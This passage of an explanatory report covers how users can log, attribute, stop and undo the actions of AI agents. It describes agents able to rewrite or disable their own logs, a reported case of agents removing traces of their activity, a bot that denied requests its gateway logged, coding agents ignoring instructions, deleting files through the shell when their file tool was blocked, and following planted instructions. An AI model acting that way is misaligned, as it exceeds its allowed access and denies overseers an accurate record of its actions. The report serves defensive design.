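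It takes much less evidence to show that an agent broke a rule. In Zhao's invented example, a company claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that someone clicked in the chat to confirm one email with an attachment, but a complete log on the company's permission server shows no approval for it. Under the company's policy, that one email is enough to contradict the claim. In another part of the example, the agent's signed log lists three emails while the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao calls that case "undecidable" and asks the auditor to name the record that would settle it.

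A private user could apply the same reasoning to the claim that her agent didn't open her mail last night. One entry in the mail provider's log, tied to the agent's own connection, would disprove it. To support the claim, she would need a log kept at a point that every route to the mailbox must pass through. NewCore's gateway came close to providing this for its two employees' connected accounts, and its log showed requests that the bot had denied making.

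### Who should hold the record?

On most home computers, the agent runs under the user's account, so any script it writes can edit the agent's log. The script can also recompute the log's hash chain, if it has one, and use the sealing key if the key is in a file the account can read. Such a log is still useful for finding ordinary mistakes, because most agents have no reason to falsify it, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent hid something.

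A separate monitor is better, but not if the agent can administer it. An agent with administrator rights could switch the monitor off for ten minutes or exclude a folder, so that every entry in the log was true but important ones were missing. It could also rewrite the log directly. Zhang says his logger's guarantees don't hold against someone with full control of the operating system. In October 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had removed traces of their activity, though its investigators could not establish whether the agents had meant to hide it.

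A remote append-only copy protects much more. The user's computer sends each entry to another machine, which accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change or delete old ones. If an agent wipes the local log, the user can still read the copy. The agent could stop the computer from sending entries, so the remote machine should also raise an alarm when they stop arriving. If the computer sends an entry every few minutes even when nothing happens, the remote machine can distinguish inactivity from a broken connection.

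Sending only the latest hash takes less data and is more private. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a logger that provides this hash so that its operators can store it in a service that prevents changes. An individual user could email it to an account the agent can't open. She could then detect a rewritten log, but not recover the original entries.

Others besides the user may need to trust the record. If she claims that an airline's agent cancelled her flight, the airline has little reason to accept a log from a laptop she controls, and she has little reason to accept one that only the airline could edit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator controls it.

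Bindschaedler and colleagues solve this by publishing a 32-byte hash of each batch of events on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. In their tests, only this method exposed a log with two conflicting versions. They estimate that publishing one hash for every hundred events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. A blockchain is worth using mainly when the two sides haven't agreed on anyone to trust. If they have, an outside timestamping service is simpler, and *NovaFabric* (2026) adds a timestamp from such a service to a signed record of each agent session. The timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time, but not that its contents are accurate.

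The company that runs the language model can also supply a second record of an agent's model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the company's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their own record exactly. But this helps only when the company isn't also responsible for the agent. xAI runs both Grok Bot and its background check-ins, so a user who doubts xAI's account can't treat xAI's copy as independent.

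Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) says that agents must be able to produce logs of their activities and that Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log". The page presents this audit log as a goal and doesn't describe a finished one that users can open. The same preview gives agents their own accounts, which could make it easier to keep them from accessing the log.

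### A record of the agent also exposes the user

A detailed log can expose private files and messages. Copying it to another machine protects it from the agent but could let another company or person read it. The user may have installed the monitor because she was worried about others seeing her private data.

OpenAI's Computer History, introduced in August 2026, shows how revealing such a record can be, though it records the user and not the agent. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*, it collects interaction events on a Mac and text obtained through the accessibility features. ChatGPT and Codex summarize this data to describe what the user has been doing, and can use the summaries in later chats. The history excludes screenshots, audio and private browsing.

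OpenAI keeps the raw event files inside the ChatGPT app's own storage area and deletes them after 48 hours. Its servers process the files to write the summaries and, according to OpenAI, don't keep them afterwards. The summaries stay on the Mac as unencrypted plain text until the user deletes them. OpenAI warns that other programs on the same macOS account may be able to read them. Those programs could include another company's agent. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes warns that the files could also give password-stealing malware a ready-made record of someone's working day.

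The retention periods suit OpenAI's purpose of giving ChatGPT context. They would suit an investigation poorly, because the detailed evidence disappears after two days while the readable and more exposed summaries stay. Even the raw events would be of limited use for checking an agent, since they cover what the user did.

Computer History gives users a good deal of control. It is off by default, and they choose which apps and websites contribute. They can pause it from the menu bar, and delete the last ten minutes, the last hour, the last day or everything. Business users need an administrator's approval to turn it on. It isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A log of the agent's actions could similarly let users read it and choose what to exclude. Letting users delete the log is more difficult, because an agent that works in the user's account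 might be able to delete it too.

### Redaction, retention and access

Deleting private details from a hash chain would normally break it. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing each link from a hash of the content instead of the content itself. After a set period, the software erases the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the erasure. It keeps the content's hash, the decision and the time, so anyone can still check the chain. In the Downloads log, the user could still prove that the agent deleted 12 files at 14:02, but not which ones.

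How long to keep the content depends on how soon a user is likely to notice a problem. NewCore's employees received an alert within moments, whereas the owner of a hidden hourly job might not discover it for three months. A sensible compromise might be to keep the full text for a few weeks and the times, actions and destinations for a year. The user would need to know when the full text will be deleted, because after that she can't answer some questions. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, whoever keeps the record can also delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that nobody removed any others.

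Incident investigators seldom need the whole log. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a user could let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand. But the keys for each batch are derived from a single batch key, so a court that obtained it could read the entire batch. The researchers present the scheme as a protection when the parties cooperate, and leave open whether destroying the keys would count as erasure under European data protection law.

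Schneier and Kelsey had already proposed letting partly trusted people see only certain types of log entry. A repair technician, for example, could see which commands the agent ran but not the user's mail, and could not change anything. Someone still has to decide who gets which access, and at work that would probably be the employer, who could then use the agent's log to monitor the employee. Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed to settle the claim, which would at least limit what anyone could learn from it.

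### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations and people who use the system in their work.

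These duties don't apply yet. Zhang, writing in February 2026, gave the start date as 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. According to Zhao, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices.

Most personal assistants probably fall outside all three articles. The listed uses include hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not sorting photographs or answering mail. A person who uses an agent for purely private purposes also isn't a deployer under the Act. If a company used the same agent to rank job applicants, the duties could apply. Even then, Article 12 requires only that the system record events. It doesn't require a hash chain or an independent writer, or specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

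Zhang argues that people should have a "right to history", a complete and verifiable record of every action an agent takes on their own hardware. He derives it from the existing idea that people may see the data others hold about them. The proposal would cover the private users whom the Act leaves out, but not agents that run on a provider's servers. Zhang's own logger also has a gap, since it records only the actions that agents submit to it.

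In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two drafts in the summer of 2026. One covers documentation for datasets and models, leaving whole systems to later work, and the other covers the evaluation of AI systems. Neither is a guide to agent logs. A September draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international standards body, comes closer. It requires tamper-evident records for agents that use its authorisation scheme, though it is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Zhao points out that its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine the action's effect. A log could meet the minimum by recording that an agent sent an email without recording who received it.

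## How can a computer tell the agent's actions from the user's?

Most computers record an agent's actions under the user's name, because operating systems grant access and write logs by account and have no category for agents. Even a complete and unaltered log can therefore mislead the user about who acted.

When Anna, the user in the Downloads example, signs in to Windows, the system attaches her account to every program she starts, and each program passes it on to the programs it starts. When one of them opens a file, Windows checks whether the account may open it. If someone has turned on file auditing, the log entry shows the same account. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* points out that an agent that calls PowerShell or Python can therefore use whatever the account can reach, unless another control stops it.

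Here are two invented and simplified log entries for deleted files:

```
time       account   sign-in   program        action   file
09:14:07   anna      0x5C3A1   explorer.exe   delete   Documents\lease-2024.pdf
09:16:52   anna      0x5C3A1   explorer.exe   delete   Documents\lease-2025.pdf
```

Anna deleted the first file herself, and a graphical agent deleted the second by clicking through File Explorer on her desktop. Both deletions came from the same account and the same program, and they share a sign-in number because they happened in one session.

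Confusing the agent's actions with the user's also causes ordinary faults. *Personal Systems* describes an agent that tries to replace a passage in a file just after the user has changed it. The edit fails because the text the agent is looking for is gone, and neither sees what the other did. If the log records both under one name, this looks like one person editing the file twice.

If the agent had its own account, the second entry would look like this:

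```
09:16:52   anna-agent   0x91F07   explorer.exe   delete   Documents\lease-2025.pdf
```

An account can also identify work that can't be traced through a process tree. Linux keeps a list of scheduled jobs for each account and runs them under that account. If the agent in the Downloads example had scheduled the hourly copy from its own account, cron would have run it under the agent's name, even after a restart. The log still wouldn't show which request led to the copying, so labels like AgentLoupe's would remain useful.

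Separate accounts help a little even if the computer keeps no file log. A new file normally belongs to the account that created it, so Anna could check an unfamiliar document's owner and see that her agent had made it. Edits and moves usually can't be traced this way because they leave the owner unchanged, and deletions can't be because the file is gone.

### Microsoft's agent workspace

Microsoft has the most detailed public design for agent accounts on a personal computer. It announced the design in October 2025, in Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), together with an experimental version of Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in a user's applications. Microsoft set itself the goal that an agent's actions be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". The preview works roughly as follows:

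1. An administrator of the computer turns on a setting called "Experimental agentic features". It is off by default, and turning it on enables it for everyone who uses the machine.
2. Windows creates a standard account for the agent, without administrator rights. Each agent has its own account and its own permissions.
3. The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user carries on in hers. It has only a limited view of her desktop.
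4. The applications the agent starts run under its account, so Windows applies that account's permissions and attributes the actions to it.
5. If the agent needs the user's files, it can request six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.

In the first version, users could keep an agent out of the six folders only by turning off the whole feature. A version from December 2025 added a settings page for each agent, where the user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". By default, Windows prompts the user for permission. The user can also share other files with the agent, as she would with another person who has an account on the computer.

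Even with these limits, the agent has broad access. It can read and write to the six folders, which for many people contain most of the files they would hate to lose. It can also open any folder that every account on the computer can open, and use any application installed for all users. The workspace therefore does more to identify the agent than to contain it. The agent's permissions would allow it to delete the lease from Documents, but if that folder were audited, the log would record the deletion under the agent's name.

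Identification can also fail if an agent saves a script to the user's desktop and she later runs it. The script runs under her account, so the system logs its effects as hers. She could still trace the script to the agent by checking the file's owner.

According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), company administrators can also switch workspaces and connectors on or off with management tools such as Intune and Group Policy, and can observe what agent accounts do with the usual event-log tools. Connectors pass through a Windows layer that handles consent and auditing, and by default Windows accepts only connectors that are packaged and signed. Developers can relax these checks on their own machines for testing.

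Giving an agent its own account doesn't by itself create log entries. File auditing is off by default, so a home computer might have separate accounts for the user and the agent but no log entries for either. The tamper-evident audit log that Microsoft has set as a goal could fill this gap.

### What Microsoft had released by late 2026

In June 2026, Microsoft moved from a single workspace to a wider set of enclosures called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer lists the files and network destinations an agent needs, and Windows enforces the list from outside the agent. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement of 7 October 2026, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the live server's configuration, but if it tries to change the configuration because that would be quicker, Windows blocks the change.

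MXC offers several kinds of container, which differ in how much they help with attribution. A process container restricts a program within the user's own environment. It is fast and suits coding agents. A session container gives the agent a separate account, desktop and clipboard. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), Windows attributes everything in such a session to the agent's identity. An agent in a process container may be just as tightly restricted, but it has no separate account to appear in the log.

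Most coding agents will probably use the lighter kind. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a page for developers, describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session, with its tool calls in containers. The agent's actions can be attributed to it through tags on its processes and their credentials. The page says Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, "will help distinguish" the agent's actions from a person's. A tag could identify the agent as well as an account could, if the log displayed the tag.

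The design had reached this point by late November 2026:

| Part of the design | State |
|---|---|
| Agent workspace with agent accounts | Preview from November 2025, off by default |
| Process containers | Generally available since 7 October 2026 |
| Session containers with a separate account | Part of the October release, on Windows only |
| Containers with hardware isolation (micro virtual machines) | Experimental |
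| Company-wide rules for containers through Intune | Announced |
| Entra support for separating agent and user activity | Announced, with conflicting reports of its release |
| Tamper-evident audit log | Stated principle |

Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had left the identity controls for later. NexPanama's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* lists Entra identity support among the features Windows had integrated by Microsoft's November conference. NexPanama may have mistaken an announcement for a release, because Microsoft's developer page still described the support in the future tense at the end of November.

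Critics of the June preview doubted the containment more than the attribution. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) summarises a technical review by the site byteiota, which found known cases of policies that allowed too much. The review also quoted Microsoft's warning that developers should not yet treat MXC profiles as security boundaries. Microsoft said on the project's GitHub page that outbound network filtering was not yet supported on Windows. This was a serious gap because a hijacked agent will often try to send data out.

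Microsoft had called the June version an early preview and promised to strengthen it. By October it considered MXC ready for general use, and it listed network destinations among the rules that MXC enforces. If MXC works as announced, this resolves the complaint about filtering. Finding out whether the overly permissive policies are gone would take an independent test. Microsoft had made a firmer commitment about the agent workspace from the start. It said in 2025 that the workspace relied on recognised security boundaries, which it would defend under its usual rules for fixing security flaws.

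### A sandbox as a record

A sandbox can help a computer tell the agent's actions from the user's even when both use the same account. If only the agent runs inside the sandbox, any action that comes from it is the agent's.

MXC's process containers can already produce a small record of this kind on Windows. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes three modes. "Enforcement" blocks operations the rules don't allow. "Learning" blocks the same operations and writes each attempt to a report. "Permissive" lets forbidden operations through and records them, so a developer can see what an agent needs before tightening the rules.

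Such a report could show a user that an agent meant to sort photographs had tried to open her browser's password file, without mixing in other programs' activity. But it covers only operations outside the rules. If the rules allow the agent to delete files in Documents, the report won't include the deletion of the lease. The feature is for developers who are adjusting permissions, and it would also need to record permitted actions before it could serve as a history for users.

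An ordinary software container, such as one made with Docker, keeps changes to its own files apart from the rest of the computer, and a developer can list which files differ from the original. But if the user shares a folder from her own disk with the container, such as a Downloads folder for the agent to tidy, the agent's changes there look like any others.

### macOS, Linux and Android

Other systems offer similar means, though they tend to separate applications or processes instead of giving each agent an account:

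| System | Means | What it limits | What it adds to visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | Permissions for each application | Access to the screen, protected files, microphone and so on | The settings show which application has each permission, but not each use |
| macOS | Seatbelt, a built-in sandbox | Files and network for one program and those it starts | Little, unless the developer collects the refusals |
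| Linux | Bubblewrap and similar sandboxes | What a process can see and reach | Little on their own |
| Linux | Separate account | Files, commands and resources | The agent's name on files, processes and log entries |
| Android | Separate user number for each app | Each app's private files | System records can name the app |

IlSoftware.it reports that MXC uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux for its process containers, so a developer can write one set of rules for three systems. The session containers, which have separate accounts, exist only on Windows, but a Mac user could manually create an ordinary second account for an agent.

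The per-application permissions on a Mac sometimes identify the wrong program. If a user starts a command-line agent in Terminal, the agent normally works with the permissions she has given Terminal. If she gave Terminal Full Disk Access two years ago for an unrelated reason, her new agent would have it too, but the settings would show only that Terminal does.

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* proposes treating an agent as another user of the machine, with its own account, because people rarely give even someone they trust full use of theirs. Linux has long had the features this requires. The agent would get its own home folder and access to other folders only when a task required it. It would not have administrator rights or belong to groups that effectively grant them, such as the one that controls Docker. A proxy would carry all its network traffic, allow only listed destinations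 and keep a log. Limits on memory, processing time and disk use would stop a runaway agent from making the computer unusable for everyone else.

The Linux audit system also has a feature that fits agents unusually well. It records both the account that originally signed in and the account whose rights a process is using. If Anna starts the agent under its own account from her session, an entry can read as follows:

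```
signed in as: anna   acting as: anna-agent   delete   Documents/lease-2025.pdf
```

This shows both that an agent acted and whose agent it was. On a family computer with several agents, that could save a good deal of guessing. A service that starts with the computer has no sign-in to record, so an agent that runs in the background would need some other link to its owner.

Linux can also identify an agent by a group of processes instead of an account. InfoQ mentions Guardian Shell, which starts each agent in its own process group and uses eBPF, the technique behind AgentSight, to apply rules to that group in the kernel. The agent's developer doesn't have to change anything. However, files on disk keep the name of the account, so a process group is less useful for identifying an agent's work after the agent has finished.

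Android comes closest to treating programs as users, because it gives each installed app its own user number in the underlying Linux system. This lets the system tell an assistant from other apps and keep it out of their private files. The separation fails when the assistant works through a broad permission. If it uses the accessibility service to press "Send" in a banking app, the banking app makes the transfer under its own user number, with the user's sign-in. The bank then records the transfer as the user's, and a log on the phone could show that the assistant pressed the button only if it recorded the press itself.

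### When the agent uses an online account

The same problem arises with a bank, mailbox or calendar, and a separate account on the computer doesn't solve it. If Anna signs in to her mail in the agent's workspace so that the agent can answer messages, Windows attributes the browser to the agent, but the mail service attributes the replies to Anna, and the recipients see her name on them.

When an agent connects through a programming interface, it usually presents a token, and the service can at least record which application holds it. A better token would name both the person and the agent. RFC 8693, a standard for exchanging tokens that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, provides for this with a field called `act`, for "actor". Reduced to the relevant fields, such a token could contain:

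```
{
  "sub":   "anna@example.com",
  "act":   { "sub": "calendar-assistant" },
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp":   1795680000
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is Anna, the calendar's owner. The actor is the agent. `scope` limits the token to reading the calendar, and `exp` is when it expires. To get the token, the agent's software sends the sign-in server one token representing Anna and another representing the agent. The server checks both and issues a new token that combines them. The calendar service can then apply Anna's permissions and write both names in its log. Anna's own token may also include a `may_act` field naming who is allowed to act for her.

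RFC 8693 calls this delegation and contrasts it with impersonation, in which the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. Under the standard, when an agent passes work to another agent, the new token has one `act` field inside another, with the current actor outermost. A service must not use the inner names to decide whether to allow a request, but they would still help Anna trace a cancelled meeting back from a travel agent's helper to the assistant she had asked.

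Companies that use Microsoft Entra can already get tokens of this kind. Microsoft documents user tokens in which the subject is a person and the actor is an agent, and separate tokens in which the agent is the subject. An agent can also have a full Entra user account for services that require one. According to Microsoft, such an account can't have a password or passkey and relies on the agent's parent identity for its credentials. On Windows 365 for Agents, where agents work on rented cloud computers, Microsoft binds the agent's account to the session instead of the machine.

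An agent's name is of limited use if nobody knows who owns the agent. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in its management service, Agent 365, between May and November 2026, and lists identifying each agent's owner among the problems that followed. Many companies also have older sign-in systems. Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, expects that some companies will have to modernise theirs before they can manage agents properly.

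General standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents and asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. The Internet Engineering Task Force's September draft on agent authorisation was unfinished. There is a standard way to put an agent's name in a token, but no general rule requires mail or calendar services to accept such tokens, record which agent acted or show this to the account's owner.

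Even a service that did all this would leave open one of the main questions from the Grok Bot case, because a calendar read that Anna requested and a background check-in at 7:46 a.m. could carry the same two names. To tell them apart, the token or the log would need to include information about the instruction, such as the conversation number or a mark for runs that started without a prompt.

A graphical agent in a signed-in browser doesn't need a delegated token. The service receives a series of clicks from Anna's browser session. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* argues for separate interfaces for agents, partly so that services can recognise them and apply different rules. But a service that can recognise agents can also block them, and the same article cites legal tension between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. A developer whose agent risks being blocked has some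 reason to keep it in the browser, acting under the user's name.

### What separation costs the user

Letting the agent share the user's account is easy because the user's applications, settings and signed-in websites are ready to use. Most of these are missing under a second account.

On Windows, an application that the user installed only for herself isn't available in the agent's workspace unless she reinstalls it for the agent or for everyone. The agent's browser doesn't have her bookmarks or sign-ins, and if she signs in to her accounts there, online services will again record the agent's actions under her name. Only an administrator can turn the feature on, so a person with a standard account on a family or office computer can't enable it herself.

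Old parts of the operating system also treat the agent as another person. In the preview, shutting down the computer during a Copilot Actions conversation could produce a warning that someone else was still using the PC and might lose unsaved work. The computer also would not go to sleep during one of these conversations. On some company machines, profiles created for agent accounts remained after the agent had finished. Microsoft lists these as known issues, and it should be able to fix them.

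Missing permissions are harder to fix, because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent will need. Clubic notes that an agent may get stuck because it can't access one file or service. A developer can study the reports and add a narrow permission. A user in a hurry is more likely to choose "Allow always", or to share her whole user folder so that the agent stops failing.

If a user shares all her folders with the agent's separate account, she loses most of the containment but keeps the attribution. The agent still opens her files under its own name, and she can later withdraw its access without changing her own. She loses both containment and attribution if she runs the agent under her own account. Giving the agent administrator rights is also worse than sharing folders, because it could then start programs under another account.

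A strict default doesn't protect users who switch it off, so a developer who wants people to keep the separation might do better to start by giving the agent fairly generous access to ordinary files, but not to passwords, mail or administrator rights. There are no good figures on how many users would switch off a strict default. Early testers of a Windows preview would be a poor guide because they had sought out the feature.

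## How can a person stop an agent and undo its actions?

Suppose Anna's log shows that the agent has deleted a lease she needs. She has to stop it from doing anything else, and then try to recover the lease. Most ways of stopping an agent do only the first. Cursor's user manual *Work with Grok Bot* recommends sending "Stop now" to end work immediately, but warns that stopping doesn't undo what the bot has already completed.

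### What continues after each way of stopping

A local agent runs on the user's own computer and can work only while that computer is on. A hosted agent runs on the provider's servers, and the user's computer mostly displays it. The same step can therefore stop one kind of agent but not the other. The hosted column is based on Grok Bot's documentation from late 2026, and other products may differ in details.

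| Way to stop | What may continue on the user's computer | What may continue on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to stop | Programs it has already started; scheduled jobs | Routines (scheduled tasks) and background check-ins |
| Closing the chat or app | Jobs it gave to the operating system; processes without a window | Everything |
| Ending the agent's process | Other programs it started; scheduled jobs, which may start it again | Everything |
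| Closing the laptop | Nothing while the computer sleeps, but work may resume when it wakes | Everything except commands on the laptop itself |
| Switching off background activity | Work in an open chat; jobs under another scheduler | Work in chats; routines |
| Removing scheduled jobs | A run already under way; jobs on other lists | A run already under way; background check-ins |
| Revoking access tokens | Work on local files; use of websites where the browser is signed in | Work on the cloud computer; use of websites where its browser is signed in |

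Closing a laptop stops two of Claude Code's three kinds of scheduled task. According to Anthropic, a desktop task runs on the user's machine and starts only while the app is open and the computer is awake. A task created with the `/loop` command runs only while its session is open, though resuming the session later restores most tasks that haven't expired. The third kind, described in Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, runs on the company's servers, so a user who closes her laptop may forget that it is still running. In Anthropic's comparison from April 2026, it was also the only kind that never showed permission prompts.

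In Grok Bot, hiding a bot from the sidebar doesn't pause its routines. Clearing an error notice doesn't undo the external action behind it, according to xAI's *Settings and notifications*. Deleting a bot removes its routines, but its files and sign-ins can remain on the cloud computer that all of the user's bots share. If the deleted bot had signed in to a mailbox there, another bot could still open that mailbox. Deletion also removes the conversation, so a user who wants to find out what happened should pause the routines first and delete the bot later.

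According to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*, only a team administrator can switch off Grok Bot's background check-ins, so an ordinary member has to ask one to do it.

A hosted agent can also act on the user's own machine. Grok Bot can run commands on a desktop that the user has linked to it, and by default she must approve each command. xAI provides a setting for each linked desktop, and the user can end this access by choosing "never". Closing a linked laptop pauses the access but doesn't affect what the bot does in the cloud.

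The quickest way to stop a local agent that is doing damage is probably to disconnect the network, end the agent's process and then look for scheduled jobs. With a hosted agent, the user should withdraw its access on the mail or calendar service's own website. The service will then refuse the agent's requests even if the provider's servers keep sending them, although some services accept tokens they have already issued until those tokens expire. Cursor stores the tokens for connected apps on its own servers, so users can't delete them from their own computers. The user also has to sign out any browser the agent has used, because blocking an app in Grok Bot doesn't block the same service's website.

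### Why a setting is stronger than an instruction

An instruction in the chat is text that the model reads, so it works only if the model still has the text in its context, gives it enough weight and controls the activity the instruction is about. With a setting outside the model, another program checks each action and refuses those that break the rule, whatever the model has written.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused files or could be made to. In 56 of them, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 reports, and in 28 the instruction was no longer in the text it was working from; some reports involved both. Instructions are lost this way in long sessions, when the control program shortens the conversation to fit the model's limits and cuts the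 user's rule, so a model that is better at following instructions wouldn't fix the problem. In 21 reports, the model followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a file or web page.

The model had no control over Grok Bot's check-ins. Cursor advises users to back safety limits with approvals and review rules rather than rely on the bot's memory alone.

Settings also fail if an agent can bypass them. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a rule covered the agent's built-in tools but not its shell. An agent whose file tool was blocked from deleting a file could still delete it by running the `rm` command. To be reliable, a setting has to apply at a point every route passes through, such as the file system for files or the mail service for mail. The reports come mostly from programmers with complaints, so they show how such rules fail but not how often.

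### Acting first and checking afterwards

Stopping an agent is less urgent if its work is easy to reverse. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes building agents around this idea. Because people find it hard to judge code before it runs, GoEX runs the code first and lets the user undo the result if she doesn't like it. Where an action can't be undone, GoEX limits what the agent can reach, an approach called damage confinement.

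GoEX looks in a table for a call that reverses a given request to an online service. If the table has none, the language model writes one, and the software records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model be wrong at most once. The reversing call has to match the original action quite exactly. For example, a call that deletes Slack messages seems to reverse one that sends a message, but it could delete too many if it takes the number of messages as an input. An application's developer can also fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to actions with a known reversal.

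The model can write a second command to reverse a database change, or the database can hold the change open until the user accepts it. Holding the change open guarantees that the user can undo it, but slows the database and may keep other people waiting. GoEX offers similar options for files, with the version-control program Git as the guaranteed one.

Patil and colleagues did not measure how often an undo succeeded. Their argument also depends on people noticing that a result is wrong, because otherwise they have no reason to undo it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often failed to notice.

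Later research has also rarely measured how well rollback works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that 27 of 435 works dealt with rollback and that hardly any evaluated it.

### Versions and snapshots

Files are the easiest things to restore, but many people still lose them. Zhong and colleagues looked at what happened after 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks. Where the outcome was known, 40% were unrecoverable, including 23% with total loss. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups, and 31% were easy to repair.

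The cases where an agent's actions were easy to undo often involved Git, which keeps earlier versions of a project's files. Git covers only the files a project tracks, so it misses the user's other documents and any file she has told it to ignore. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that adds two records. One is a log that saves each file's contents before the agent's tools change it, so a single command can reverse the last operation. Shell commands bypass this log, so the agent also saves a copy of the project to a second, hidden Git store at every step that modifies files.

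A file-system snapshot covers more, because it preserves a whole folder or disk as it was at one moment. Suppose Anna's computer takes a snapshot every hour, and the agent deletes her household budget at 14:50. If she immediately restores the disk to its 14:00 snapshot, she recovers the budget but loses everything she did herself in those 50 minutes.

If she notices later, she loses more. Suppose she works without a break and discovers the deletion at 15:30. The 15:00 snapshot already lacks the budget, so she has to go back to 14:00 and loses 90 minutes. If snapshots come every T minutes, errors are equally likely at any time, and she takes D minutes to notice, her average loss is

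T/2 + D

If a user's system takes hourly snapshots and she notices an agent's mistake 40 minutes after it happens, restoring the last snapshot from before the mistake loses an average of 70 minutes of work. Taking a snapshot every six minutes reduces the average loss only to 43 minutes, so beyond a certain point she gains more from noticing mistakes sooner. Database engineers set a limit on how much recent work can be lost, called a recovery-point objective, and a separate limit on how long the repair may take. *Always-On Agents* recommends that people who test agents adopt both.

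Anna can avoid most of the loss if a record shows which changes were the agent's, because she can then restore only those files. But a snapshot can return only what it contains. Suppose she had written a letter after 14:00 and had also updated the budget at 14:40, ten minutes before the agent deleted it:

| Method | Anna's letter | The budget |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole disk to 14:00 | Lost | Back, without her 14:40 update |
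| Restore only the files the agent changed | Kept | Back, without her 14:40 update |
| Undo from a log that saved each file before the agent changed it | Kept | Back, with her update |

Knowing who made each change is therefore enough to save the letter but not the update. To save both, the computer has to make a copy at the moment the agent acts. If Anna and the agent have edited the same file since the snapshot, someone may still have to separate their changes by hand.

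### Changes that wait for approval

Staging avoids much of this trouble by keeping the agent's changes separate from the user's real files. The agent works on what looks like the real disk, but the system stores its changes elsewhere. When the agent finishes, the user either commits the changes, which applies them to her real files, or discards them.

Zhong and colleagues built a Linux file system of this kind, called YoloFS, which also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. They tested it on 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking program that also deleted source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and returned to an earlier snapshot in 8 of the 11 projects. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for part of the task, but the real files were still intact and a user could have rejected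 the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11.

These are good results, but the projects had at most 41 lines of code, and the test doesn't show whether a user would have caught the last three. In one of them, the agent noted that a folder of source code was gone but considered this normal for the task, and a hurried user might well agree.

Claude Code completed 99% of 112 ordinary file tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Writing to a large file was at most 2% slower with YoloFS than on the normal file system. In the same test, writing was about 85% slower with BranchFS, the file system from *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), which gives an agent separate branches to try out and discard. Zhong and colleagues were comparing their own system with a rival, so an independent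 comparison would be useful.

If Anna's agent had worked in YoloFS, she could have discarded its deletion at 14:50 without affecting her letter or her updated budget. But if she accepted the agent's work, it might overwrite edits she had made in the meantime to the same files, because a commit in YoloFS, as published, installs the agent's version of each changed file.

Staging works only for actions the system can hold back. *Cordon* (2026), a similar design, either blocks an operation it couldn't reverse or records that the agent performed it. The record is useful to someone deciding whether to discard a session, because discarding the files won't recall an email the agent sent.

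### Letting the agent repair its own mistakes

Many users will ask the agent to put things right, but its attempt may do lasting harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines agents that write a block of code to carry out several actions in simulated everyday applications. Sometimes the code failed after some of the actions had taken effect, and the agent rewrote it and continued. In 30 of 143 such cases, the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Trofimov and Novikov put the rate at 24.6%.

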